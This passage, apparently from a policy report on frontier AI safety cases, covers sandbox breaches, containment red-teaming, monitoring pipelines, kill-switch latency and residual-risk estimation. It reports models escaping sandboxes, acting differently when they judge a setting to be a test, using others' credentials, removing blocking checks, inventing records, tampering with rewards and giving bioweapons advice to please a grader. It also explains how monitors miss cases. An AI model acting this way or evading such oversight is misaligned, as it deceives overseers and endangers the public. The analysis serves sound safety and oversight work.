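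OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had also assumed that the sandbox would hold. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, points out in a letter to Anthropic that an internal OpenAI team had an earlier warning in late May, when it saw the models communicating without authorisation, but that nobody escalated it.

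Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found three breaches, which had a simpler cause. An outside evaluator's test environment had internet access by mistake, while the prompt told the models that they had none. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The earliest breach, in April, went unnoticed for about three months.

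Reviewing a sample of runs finds common problems but often misses rare ones. If each of the three breaches happened in a single run, a random 10% of the 141,006 runs would have had only a 27% chance of including any of them, and a random 1% a 3% chance. The monitor would still have had to recognise any breach in the sample. Casar also complains that Anthropic has not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the runs cover, or whether it can rule out further breaches. Without those facts, readers can't derive a meaningful breach rate from "three in 141,006".

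Failed isolation was not always the cause of unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 took such actions in tests where AISI had deliberately given it internet access, so protection had to come from the model's alignment and from monitoring.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Under OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning, the managers of a run submit a safety case to several senior reviewers, each of whom can veto it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist as reviewers. The managers remain responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should take both into account.

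OpenAI recommends testing containment by using checkpoints, which are saved copies of the frontier model in training, to attack the sandbox, the surrounding research infrastructure and the outer network boundary. The Indian Express adds that developers should attack every service the model could reach during the run. An older model would be a weaker attacker than the one the sandbox has to contain. Even a checkpoint may be weaker than the same model a month later, so the developer has to repeat the test as training continues.

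The guidelines also recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage. Otherwise a model with wide access might alter the record of what it did, or an employee might do so by accident, and the developer could no longer trust its count of incidents. If a model turns out to be misaligned, the developer should be able to trace where its output went, for example into another model's training data.

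When monitoring raises a high-priority alert, the system pages someone on call. If nobody acknowledges the alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically, so a missed alert delays training but doesn't let the model keep running unsupervised. A public safety case should state the time limit and how often it has run out.

### Attacking the sandbox

On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes, a configuration error let a model in training reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused frontier training until 1 October and used teams of agents to look for other weaknesses. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, some services still had outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. The agents found that almost every one of these services had vulnerabilities that gave limited forms of internet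 access.

In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That claim is compatible with the long list of vulnerabilities because it covers containment and monitoring together. The sandbox leaked but the monitors detected it, so a safety case can't count the sandbox as a full barrier by itself.

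OpenAI has since made this kind of red-teaming part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the attacks used hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI concedes that complete isolation is not currently feasible and that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses. The vulnerabilities found so far are good evidence of the attackers' skill, but readers need the results of the next round of attacks to judge whether the repaired sandbox is secure.

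Anthropic now asks outside evaluators who use its models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape, ideally from inside a second sandbox. It also asks them to check that each task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for a way around it. Anthropic wants boundaries written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a false description gives the model a reason to doubt that anything it sees is real.

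### When a model recognises the test

That doubt may have contributed to Anthropic's breaches. In its preliminary findings, Anthropic suggests that the models saw evidence of the real internet but interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. According to a passage Casar quotes, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

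OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with a strong tendency to reason about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The usual worry is the reverse, that a model behaves well in tests because it thinks it is being watched. The gap may depend on what the model thinks the test is for. A model that thinks its skill is being tested, for instance, might ignore a warning it would otherwise obey. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores can help rank models, but they don't show how often a model will misbehave after release.

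A safety case should report how often the model appeared to recognise a test, and how it behaved with and without that recognition. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model seems to recognise 600 of 1,000 scenarios as tests. It misbehaves in two of those 600 and in 20 of the other 400. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is 2.2%, but the 5% rate in the scenarios it didn't seem to recognise matters more for real use. Even 5% may be an underestimate, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

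OpenAI tries to make tests harder for a new model to recognise by having it continue real conversations with identifying details removed. Another model simulates any tool replies. Inconsistencies in those replies can still reveal that the setting is artificial, and newer models are better at spotting them.

Real use also reveals failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that went through the company's existing evaluations, then failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. It found that models that improved on the new tests also behaved more safely in real use, which is better evidence that a test is valid than its realism alone.

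OpenAI looks for rare failures by giving auditing agents a lot of computing power and letting them alter tasks and try again after seeing how a model responds. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make this auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

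A developer should try its alignment tests on a misaligned model, because a clean result means little if the tests could not have detected one. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The tests can therefore detect misalignment, at least of this fairly blatant kind.

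### Whether the reasoning stays informative

Much of this evidence comes from reading what a model writes while it works through a problem. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A monitor can catch a model more easily if it writes that it intends to cheat than if it cheats without saying so. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) presents evidence that deliberative alignment reduces scheming, but acknowledges that this evidence depends on being able to read and trust the model's reasoning.

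Training can destroy that advantage. If a grader sees the reasoning and marks a model down for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI's guidelines therefore say that automated graders should not see the reasoning. Anthropic also tries to avoid this, but found in the spring that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to train on reasoning. A safety case should state what share of training was affected and whether that included the model in question.

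The developer can also measure how much the model's reasoning helps a monitor. Suppose the monitor catches 90 of 100 planted cases when it can read the reasoning and 60 when it sees only the actions. If the figures for the next model are 65 and 60, the reasoning has lost most of its value as evidence, even if the model still writes as much of it.

### Coverage and detection rates

OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement-learning run, evaluation and tool-equipped environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors all internal traffic to Codex, its coding agent, and "most" work by other models above a lower capability level. The Hugging Face incident began in work that OpenAI had left unmonitored because it considered other work riskier, so readers should ask what percentage "most" means and what remains unmonitored. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20%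 as much compute as the inference being monitored, which gives any developer a reason to reduce coverage later.

OpenAI's monitoring system starts with activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. Flagged activity goes to a reviewing model and, if it still looks suspicious, to an investigating agent that can read the full history. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of unflagged activity. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* notes that frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic go straight to the reviewing model.

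The random sample can be used to estimate how many cases the probes miss. Suppose the probes flag 540 genuine cases, and the 5% sample contains three that they missed. They then probably missed about 60 cases (3 ÷ 0.05) and caught 540 of 600, or 90%. With only three cases in the sample, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 175. The estimate also leaves out any cases the reviewer fails to recognise, and a single disastrous case that gets past the probes has only a 5% chance of being in the sample.

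OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original incident. Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published. The replay is also an easy test, because OpenAI expanded the system in response to that incident.

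The September escape is better evidence, since the monitors had to detect it while it was happening. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that they flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But real detections don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other cases the monitors missed. To measure the rate, the developer has to plant a known number of cases in ordinary work, including kinds that the monitors' designers have not seen, and count how many the monitors catch.

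The count should include how people respond to alerts. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. If a monitor detects 95% of cases and staff believe four out of five of those alerts, only 76% of cases lead to action.

### From alert to stop

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job gets an identification number and every job involving agents must have an approved safety case. Before a model produces output for a job, the software running the model checks whether Control Room still authorises the job. If a person or a monitor has ordered a stop, Control Room withholds authorisation, and the model stops producing output for that job within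 35 seconds. The delay comes from storing recent authorisations so that the system can handle the volume of requests.

If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. This already applied to frontier research and would soon cover the rest, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also checks continuously for models running outside the system, and this kind of check could have found Anthropic's contractor route.

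The 35 seconds begin only when someone orders the stop. OpenAI's other time limits are much longer:

| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| The reviewing model checks the agent's latest work | 30 minutes, which OpenAI is moving towards for frontier training and Codex |
| The system alerts staff after concerning activity surfaces | 30 minutes, as an aim |
| Staff decide whether a top-priority alert is false | 30 minutes, after which they are expected to pause the activity |
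| The stop takes effect | 35 seconds |

If every step took the maximum time allowed, more than 90 minutes would pass between the harmful action and the stop. In September the first human response came much sooner, but a safety case should state the full time from action to stop and how often the developer has met it in unannounced drills. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped, or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

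CIOL also explains that the underlying research process may keep running after the model loses its authorisation. A program an agent has already started could therefore keep doing damage, so a drill should measure both when the model's output stops and when all effects stop. Whether 90 minutes is fast enough depends on how quickly a model could cause serious harm. The agents in July took more than 30 hours to get from their sandbox into Hugging Face's systems, but a more capable model might need much less time.

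## Estimating and stating the residual risk

A model can do damage in the 90 minutes before a stop takes effect, and a few dangerous requests get past even a good classifier. Whoever writes a safety case has to estimate how much harm is still possible with these measures in place, and state it so that someone outside the company can judge whether it is too much.

### Inherent, residual, marginal and absolute risk

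Inherent risk is the risk a system would pose without any mitigations, and residual risk is what remains with them in place. Readers need both figures. Suppose two developers each report a residual risk of nine expected deaths a year. Without mitigations, the first developer's model would cause ten expected deaths a year and the second's would cause 180. If the mitigations fail, the risk from the first model rises only from nine to ten, while the risk from the second rises 20-fold. The second developer therefore needs much better evidence that its mitigations will keep working.

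Either figure can be marginal or absolute. In most fields, a product's absolute risk is the total risk from that product. Anthropic's reports instead use "absolute" risk to mean the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. That assumption is false, but the measure is useful because it can show whether practices that add little risk at one developer would add up to a serious risk if every developer followed them.

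Marginal risk can change without the developer doing anything. If a rival sells an equally capable model with no safeguards, attackers will probably use that one, and the marginal risk of a well-protected model is close to zero. If the rival adds safeguards or withdraws its model, the attackers return to the protected one. A developer that relies on low marginal risk has to reassess it whenever the market changes, which may be every few weeks.

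### Anthropic's formula

In the misalignment chapter of its August 2026 report, Anthropic splits the risk from each kind of misalignment into three factors, multiplies them and adds up the results. In symbols:

R = Σ Pₖ × Hₖ × Uₖ

Pₖ is the probability that misalignment of kind k occurs, Hₖ is the expected harm if it does and nothing stops it, and Uₖ is the fraction of that harm that the mitigations fail to prevent. Anthropic's claims supply words where the numbers would go:

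| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? (P) | Expected harm if it does (H) | Is the harm mitigated? (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, rated together with H (Claim 4) | Low, rated together with P (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

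This sum excludes harm through routes outside the eight listed pathways and harm from deliberately engineered misalignment. Anthropic argues in Claims 7 and 8 that both risks are low.

The formula is true by definition, but it doesn't supply any of the values. The missing rating for pervasive misalignment could matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of such misalignment is 2% and the mitigations would fail to prevent 40% of the harm. If a model misaligned in this way had a one-in-1,000 chance of killing ten million people, H would be 10,000 deaths, and this kind of misalignment would contribute 80 expected deaths (0.02 × 10,000 × 0.4). If the chance were one in ten, which Anthropic's wording also allows, it would contribute 8,000.

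Multiplying averages can also understate the risk, because one unknown fact may raise several factors at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the models can hide from Anthropic's oversight, which is unlikely according to Claim 1. If they can't hide, the probability of unknown misalignment (P) is 1% and the mitigations miss 10% of the harm (U). If they can, P is 20% and U is 90%. The averages are 2.9% for P and 18% for U, and their product is about 0.5%. But multiplying P by U within each case before averaging gives 1.9%, more than three times as much, and about 95% of that comes from the case in which the models can hide. When an unknown fact affects several factors, a developer should therefore calculate the risk separately for each possibility, then average the results, weighted by probability.

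Measuring U is difficult too. The formula uses the fraction of harm that gets past the mitigations, but a test of monitoring usually measures the fraction of incidents that gets past them. If monitors stop 99 incidents that would each have done one unit of harm, and miss one that does 1,000 units, they have stopped 99% of the incidents but only 9% of the harm.

### A worked misuse estimate

Misuse is easier to quantify because analysts can at least estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the chance of success separately. All the figures in this example are invented.

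Suppose twenty groups a year try to release a dangerous pathogen. Without the model, each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, which gives 0.02 successes a year. With the model and no safeguards, the chance is 1%, which gives 0.2. The model's uplift is therefore 0.18 successes a year. The developer adds safeguards that stop 95% of this uplift wherever they run. It also assumes that each success kills 1,000 people.

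| Safeguards | Added successes a year | Expected added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 180 |
| Stop 95%, on all traffic | 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.009 | 9 |
| Stop 95%, on 90% of traffic | 0.18 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.0261 | 26.1 |
| Stop everything, on 90% of traffic | 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018 | 18 |

Leaving 10% of the traffic without safeguards nearly triples the risk. Even perfect safeguards on the other 90% leave twice as many expected deaths as imperfect safeguards on all of it, so a developer with an unprotected route reduces risk more by closing that route than by improving its classifier.

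The calculation assumes that attackers are spread evenly across the traffic. If they learn which route is open, as some contractors might have during Anthropic's eleven-month gap, they can all use it, and the expected deaths rise back to 180.

The developer should report the probability and the size of the event as well as the average number of deaths. In this example, an attack that the model made possible succeeds about once every 38 years (1 ÷ 0.0261) and kills 1,000 people, which averages 26 deaths a year. A dangerous stretch of road where about two people die every month has the same average, but people may reasonably tolerate the road and not the attack.

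The estimate of inherent risk also depends on the baseline. If other companies' unprotected models already gave each group a 0.9% chance of success, the developer could truthfully report an inherent risk of 20 expected deaths a year instead of 180.

### Which uncertainty matters most

A developer can find out which guess matters most by changing one input at a time and leaving the others alone. Starting from 26.1 expected deaths a year, with safeguards on 90% of the traffic, the results are:

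| Input | Range tried | Expected added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try each year | 10 to 40 | 13 to 52 |
| Chance of success with the unprotected model | 0.5% to 2% | 12 to 55 |
| Share of uplift stopped where the safeguards run | 99% down to 80% | 20 to 50 |
| Share of traffic covered | 100% down to 50% | 9 to 95 |
| Deaths per success | 100 to 10,000 | 2.6 to 261 |

Deaths per success has the largest effect, because the estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of ten. Red-teaming would not narrow that range, because the number of deaths depends on the pathogen, the place and the public-health response. Coverage has the second-largest effect, and the developer can determine it by checking its own systems.

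The estimate ranges from 0.04 added deaths a year, with every input at its best value, to 4,560, with every input at its worst. Both extremes are unlikely because independent errors partly cancel. Combining the input ranges on a logarithmic scale, and treating the errors as independent, gives a range from about two to several hundred deaths a year. Uncertainty about deaths per success accounts for about two-thirds of that spread. A developer that published only the estimate of 26.1 would leave out most of what it knew about the uncertainty.

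### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic states its overall conclusions in words. The February ratings below come from the summary of its report. The August rating for misalignment comes from Axios, and the other August ratings come from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" | Very low but not negligible | Low |
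| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty | Low |

Axios reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating for known weapons rose from "very low" to "low" because of the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, and The Next Web describes that change as reflecting uncertainty more than new evidence. On automated research, Anthropic's clearest tests had saturated, and Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production systems.

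The misalignment rating is hard to follow between those two dates. In April, an interim assessment by Anthropic put the risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that its assessment "remains that risk is low". In its August report, it raised the rating from "very low" to "low", the level it had apparently already given in June. Anthropic was probably using "low" loosely in June to include "very low", as it had in February, when it concluded that risks were "low" for all four threats after rating three of them "very low".

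The February and April ratings also cover different sets of harms. In February, Anthropic's definition of sabotage included harm a model does inadvertently, and listed "innocent mistakes" as one cause. The April definition excluded "honest mistakes".

The rating for new weapons stayed at "low", although the reasons for it must have changed. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet uplift well-resourced attackers, and the only current mitigation it listed was continued monitoring of its models' capabilities. By June it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" such attackers. Both ratings may be right, if safeguards now provide the protection that the models' lack of ability used to provide. In that case, the inherent risk would have risen sharply while the residual risk stayed roughly the same, and the ratings don't show this.

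A risk rating can also be out of date on the day it is published. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth breach to the three that the company disclosed in July. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside system in a similarly misconfigured test. Anthropic's first search missed that set of transcripts, and the company didn't find out about the breach until August. Its February sabotage risk rating, which mainly covered Opus 4.6, therefore didn't take the breach into account.

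Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as severe. This is fairly strong evidence that breaches of this kind are rare, though any breach missed at either stage would not have been counted.

### What "low" means

Anthropic's February summary gave no probability or number of deaths for any of the ratings. The sabotage chapter comes closer to a scale. Anthropic would consider harm from sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It would consider the harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. These descriptions help readers rank situations, but most real situations lie between the two.

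Anthropic does use a number to describe the size of the harm. It is mainly concerned about sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by raising it by half or more. Readers can't turn this into a level of risk without the starting likelihood, because an increase of half adds half a percentage point if the likelihood was 1% and ten points if it was 20%.

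People who agree on a word for a probability often disagree about what it means. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had in mind when they approved the phrase "serious possibility" in a report on a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. To avoid this problem, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes a scale on which "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. If Anthropic meant the same by "very unlikely" in Claim 3, it would be accepting up to a one-in-ten chance that its models were severely and pervasively misaligned. Anthropic probably means a much smaller probability, but it could remove the doubt by publishing its own scale.

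The same problem makes agreement between reviewers less informative. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarises METR as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk is low. If by "low" METR means one in 100,000 and Anthropic means one in 100, their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000.

### The case for numbers

Researchers have begun to build quantitative models of AI risk, mostly for cyberattacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says this work is at an early stage compared with similar work in other safety-critical industries. It describes an approach in which researchers choose representative scenarios and break each into a sequence of events. They estimate how that sequence would go without AI, find test scores or other indicators that suggest how much AI changes each step, and combine the estimates into an overall figure. So far,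 researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sorts the inputs to a risk estimate into three types: how often someone starts the sequence, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm results. The invented pathogen example uses the same three types. The paper criticises current safety frameworks for focusing on capabilities and mitigations, because a dangerous capability is only the source of a risk. A developer with a quantitative model can trace how a red-team result or an uplift study changes the expected harm.

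*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) took estimates for the cyberattack models from a Delphi study, in which experts typically give their estimates separately, see what the others said and then revise. Critics often say that such studies take too much work to repeat for every risk, so the researchers also tried using language models as experts. This takes little enough work to repeat with each new release, but a developer that used its own model this way would have to show that the model's estimates were good and that it did not tend to underrate risks from itself.

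The main argument for publishing such numbers is that experts can then see exactly where they disagree. Two reviewers who both call a risk "low" may never discover that one expects 20 attempts a year and the other 200. If both wrote down their inputs, they would see the difference and could look for police or intelligence records that might settle the question. Test designers can also use the numbers to see which new benchmark would reduce the uncertainty most. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, benefits like these led the nuclear and aviation industries to move from qualitative to quantitative assessment.

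Real events can also prove an estimate wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage when actual losses have not changed, which would be a good reason to review the model. This check works for cybercrime, which causes losses every year, but it works poorly for rare disasters. At the pathogen example's rate of 0.0261 successes a year, the chance of ten years without a success is 77%. If the true rate were 0.1 a year, nearly four times as high, the chance would still be 37%, so ten years without a success would hardly distinguish between the two rates.

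### The case against them

A number can look much better founded than it is. Someone who reads "26.1 expected deaths" may assume the figure was measured, although the only input in that example that a developer could measure directly is the share of traffic covered. The figure is also easy to quote without its range. The person calculating it can also adjust five uncertain inputs slightly in the company's favour, each by an amount no reviewer would object to. If each of five factors is 30% too low, the product is about 83% too low (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

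Quantitative models also leave out whatever nobody thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes this as the central limitation of current risk analysis, because analysts can't assign a probability to a catastrophe that isn't on their list. If Anthropic had published a calculation for biological misuse in February, the result would have been precise but badly wrong, because Anthropic would presumably have entered 100% for coverage of contractor traffic or not listed that traffic at all.

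*Dark Speculation* proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios, including their causes and the points where someone could have intervened, while another group estimates how likely and how costly each would be, as an insurance underwriter does. It recommends keeping the groups independent and working on several categories of risk in parallel. Independence is useful because people who expect to defend a probability tend to leave out scenarios that sound far-fetched. A scenario writer might well have come up with "someone sets the wrong flag and the classifier never runs". The paper acknowledges that the method still can't show that the list of scenarios is complete.

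These objections are reasons not to publish a single figure, but they don't make verbal ratings a better choice. Anthropic's "very low" rating in February relied on the same mistaken belief about its classifiers, and it was harder to correct because readers couldn't see how much it depended on coverage. A developer that finds "26.1" too precise can say "between two and several hundred deaths a year, most likely in the tens". If it can't narrow the range to less than a factor of 1,000, it should tell readers so, because a rating of "low" would then be a guess.

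### How other industries judge what remains

British regulators use three bands to judge whether an estimated residual risk is acceptable. Above an upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. Below a lower limit, it is broadly acceptable, and the operator needs to do little more than keep it there. For the public around a nuclear plant, Koessler and colleagues cite an upper limit of one in 10,000 a year and a lower limit of one in a million a year. Between the limits, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

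The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if it can show that the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk the precaution would remove.

In the pathogen example, extending the safeguards to all traffic would prevent 17.1 expected deaths a year. Suppose society is willing to pay £2 million to prevent one death. If the extension costs £20 million a year, or about £1.2 million per death prevented, the developer clearly has to pay for it. If it costs £50 million a year, or £2.9 million per death prevented, the cost is more than the benefit but not grossly more, so the developer probably still has to pay. If it costs £1 billion a year, or £58 million per death prevented,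 the developer could refuse.

ALARP is a stricter test than the one Anthropic applied in February, when it concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". A company could pass that test by a wide margin because its models do a great deal of good, even if it had failed to adopt a cheap safeguard. To meet ALARP, it would have to list the further measures it considered and explain why it rejected each one. Developers could publish such a list today, even though nobody has set an upper limit on acceptable risk from AI.

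Limits on the risk to one person suit AI badly. Spread over a country of 60 million, the 26 expected deaths in the example give each resident a yearly risk of about one in 2.3 million, which British regulators would call broadly acceptable. Yet the event would kill 1,000 people. Regulators therefore also consider how often an accident may kill many people at once. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has proposed treating an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its likelihood exceeds one in 5,000 a year. The model in the example adds a likelihood of one in 38, about 130 times that limit. The comparison is rough, because the Executive proposed its limit for a single industrial site and people use a frontier model all over the world.

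Stricter limits soon become impossible to verify by testing alone. The objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch was to keep the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. To meet it in the pathogen example, the safeguards could let through only one part in 1.8 million of the uplift. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this with red-teaming alone would take more than five million independent failed attacks. A developer with a capable model would therefore need other evidence, for instance that far fewer groups try or that most of them fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

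### What to state in public

A public statement of residual risk can be short. The following one uses the pathogen example, so all its figures are invented. Its rating uses the Health and Safety Executive's limit as a scale.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The scenario | A small group uses the model to produce and release a dangerous pathogen. |
| The estimate or rating, with its meaning | With safeguards in place, the model adds a 2.6% yearly chance of an attack that kills about 1,000 people. We rate this "high", which we use for any yearly chance above one in 5,000 of an event with 50 or more deaths. |
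| The range | From about two to several hundred expected deaths a year, mainly because we don't know how many people an attack would kill. |
| The assumptions | Twenty groups try each year. The safeguards stop 95% of the uplift where they run. Attackers are no more likely than other users to be on an unprotected route. |
| The largest known weakness | A tenth of our traffic has no safeguards. If attackers all used it, the expected deaths would rise from 26 to 180 a year. |
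| Who bears the risk | The people near an attack, most of whom have never used the model. The company and its customers receive most of the benefits. |

The entry on the largest weakness is the most useful to a reviewer, provided the developer explains how much the estimate would change if the weakness proved real. Anthropic's August report lists four limitations of its misalignment assessment, including that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. Readers would learn more if Anthropic also stated what the rating would become in each case. The rating is fairly robust if stronger covert capabilities would move it from "low" to "moderate", but it depends almost entirely on Claim 1 if they would move it to "very high".

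A developer should close an unprotected route before describing it in public, and then publish risk estimates for the periods before and after the closure. People who were exposed while the route was open can no longer avoid that risk, but they can use the estimates to judge how much to trust the next one.

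## Deciding whether deployment must wait

After estimating the residual risk, a developer has to decide whether to deploy the model. By then the developer usually has a launch date, customers and competitors to think about, so it should write down, before seeing the test results, what would make it delay deployment and what would end the delay.

### When to wait

Any one of these conditions is enough reason to wait, and a reviewer can check all of them:

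| Condition | What a reviewer checks | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|
| The model has reached a capability threshold, or the developer can't rule this out, and there is no safety case for that level | The latest test scores, and the level that the current safety case covers | A safety case for the higher level, or better tests that rule the ability out |
| A mitigation that the argument depends on is untested, has failed its test or isn't running in the deployed configuration | A test report for each mitigation, with the pass level, the version and the routes it covers | A pass on the version and routes that people will use |
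| The residual risk is above the developer's stated limit | The estimate and its range, next to the limit | Stronger mitigations, a narrower release, or new evidence about an input to the estimate |

Because a mitigation has to run in the deployed configuration, Anthropic should have kept its contractor route closed until the classifiers worked there.

When risk estimates span a wide range, the developer has to decide beforehand whether to compare the best estimate or the upper end with the limit. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever passes. In the pathogen example, the best estimate was 26 added deaths a year and the range ran from two to several hundred, so with a limit of 50, the best estimate would pass and the upper end would fail.

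Somebody outside the project should also be able to check the condition for ending the wait, such as "the newest checkpoint has attacked the repaired sandbox for two weeks without getting out". If a developer says only that it will resume once it feels confident, outsiders can't tell whether it resumed because its safeguards improved or because it grew impatient.

### What exactly has to wait

A developer can hold back training, internal use, release to a few customers or release to everyone. Before training, it needs to know whether anyone could steal the model files and whether the sandbox would contain the model. Before internal use, it needs to know what the model might do with access to staff messages, code and infrastructure. A release to a few customers adds the risk of misuse, but the developer can vet each customer and quickly cut off access. A wide release gives everyone else access,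 including people who will search for jailbreaks full-time. If the developer publishes the model files, it can't take them back.

A limited release can reduce misuse as much as a good classifier. In the pathogen example, the model without safeguards adds 180 expected deaths a year. If vetting kept out 19 of every 20 groups that would use the model for an attack, expected deaths would fall to 9 a year, the same as with safeguards that stop 95% of the uplift on all traffic. The developer would need evidence for either figure.

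### What the written rules require

The main rules differ in which of these stages they cover.

| Rule | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Sufficient safeguards during development at Critical | Covered at Critical, as part of development | Sufficient safeguards before deployment at High |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI may approve further development if the residual risk is acceptable | The same, where applicable | No deployment while the residual risk is above acceptable levels |
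| EU Code of Practice | Only if the company has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable | The same | The same |
| Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 | Recommended levels of security for the model files | For automated AI research, a safety case review before large-scale use | General availability only after a safety case review |

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and can recommend anything from approval to stronger protections, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The group therefore has less power over a release than reviewers have over a training run under the September guidelines, which let any reviewer veto the run. In the same guidelines, OpenAI argues that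 developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, which would make waiting the default during training.

Under the governance framework, OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Publishing those conditions would take little effort and would let readers tell when OpenAI ought to restrict or withdraw a model already on sale.

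The EU's code has the broadest rule. Companies that sign it agree to develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or can be expected to become so soon, the company has to act before proceeding. It can withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, add mitigations, and then assess the risks again. The rule's weakness is that companies write their own criteria for "acceptable", and signing is voluntary.

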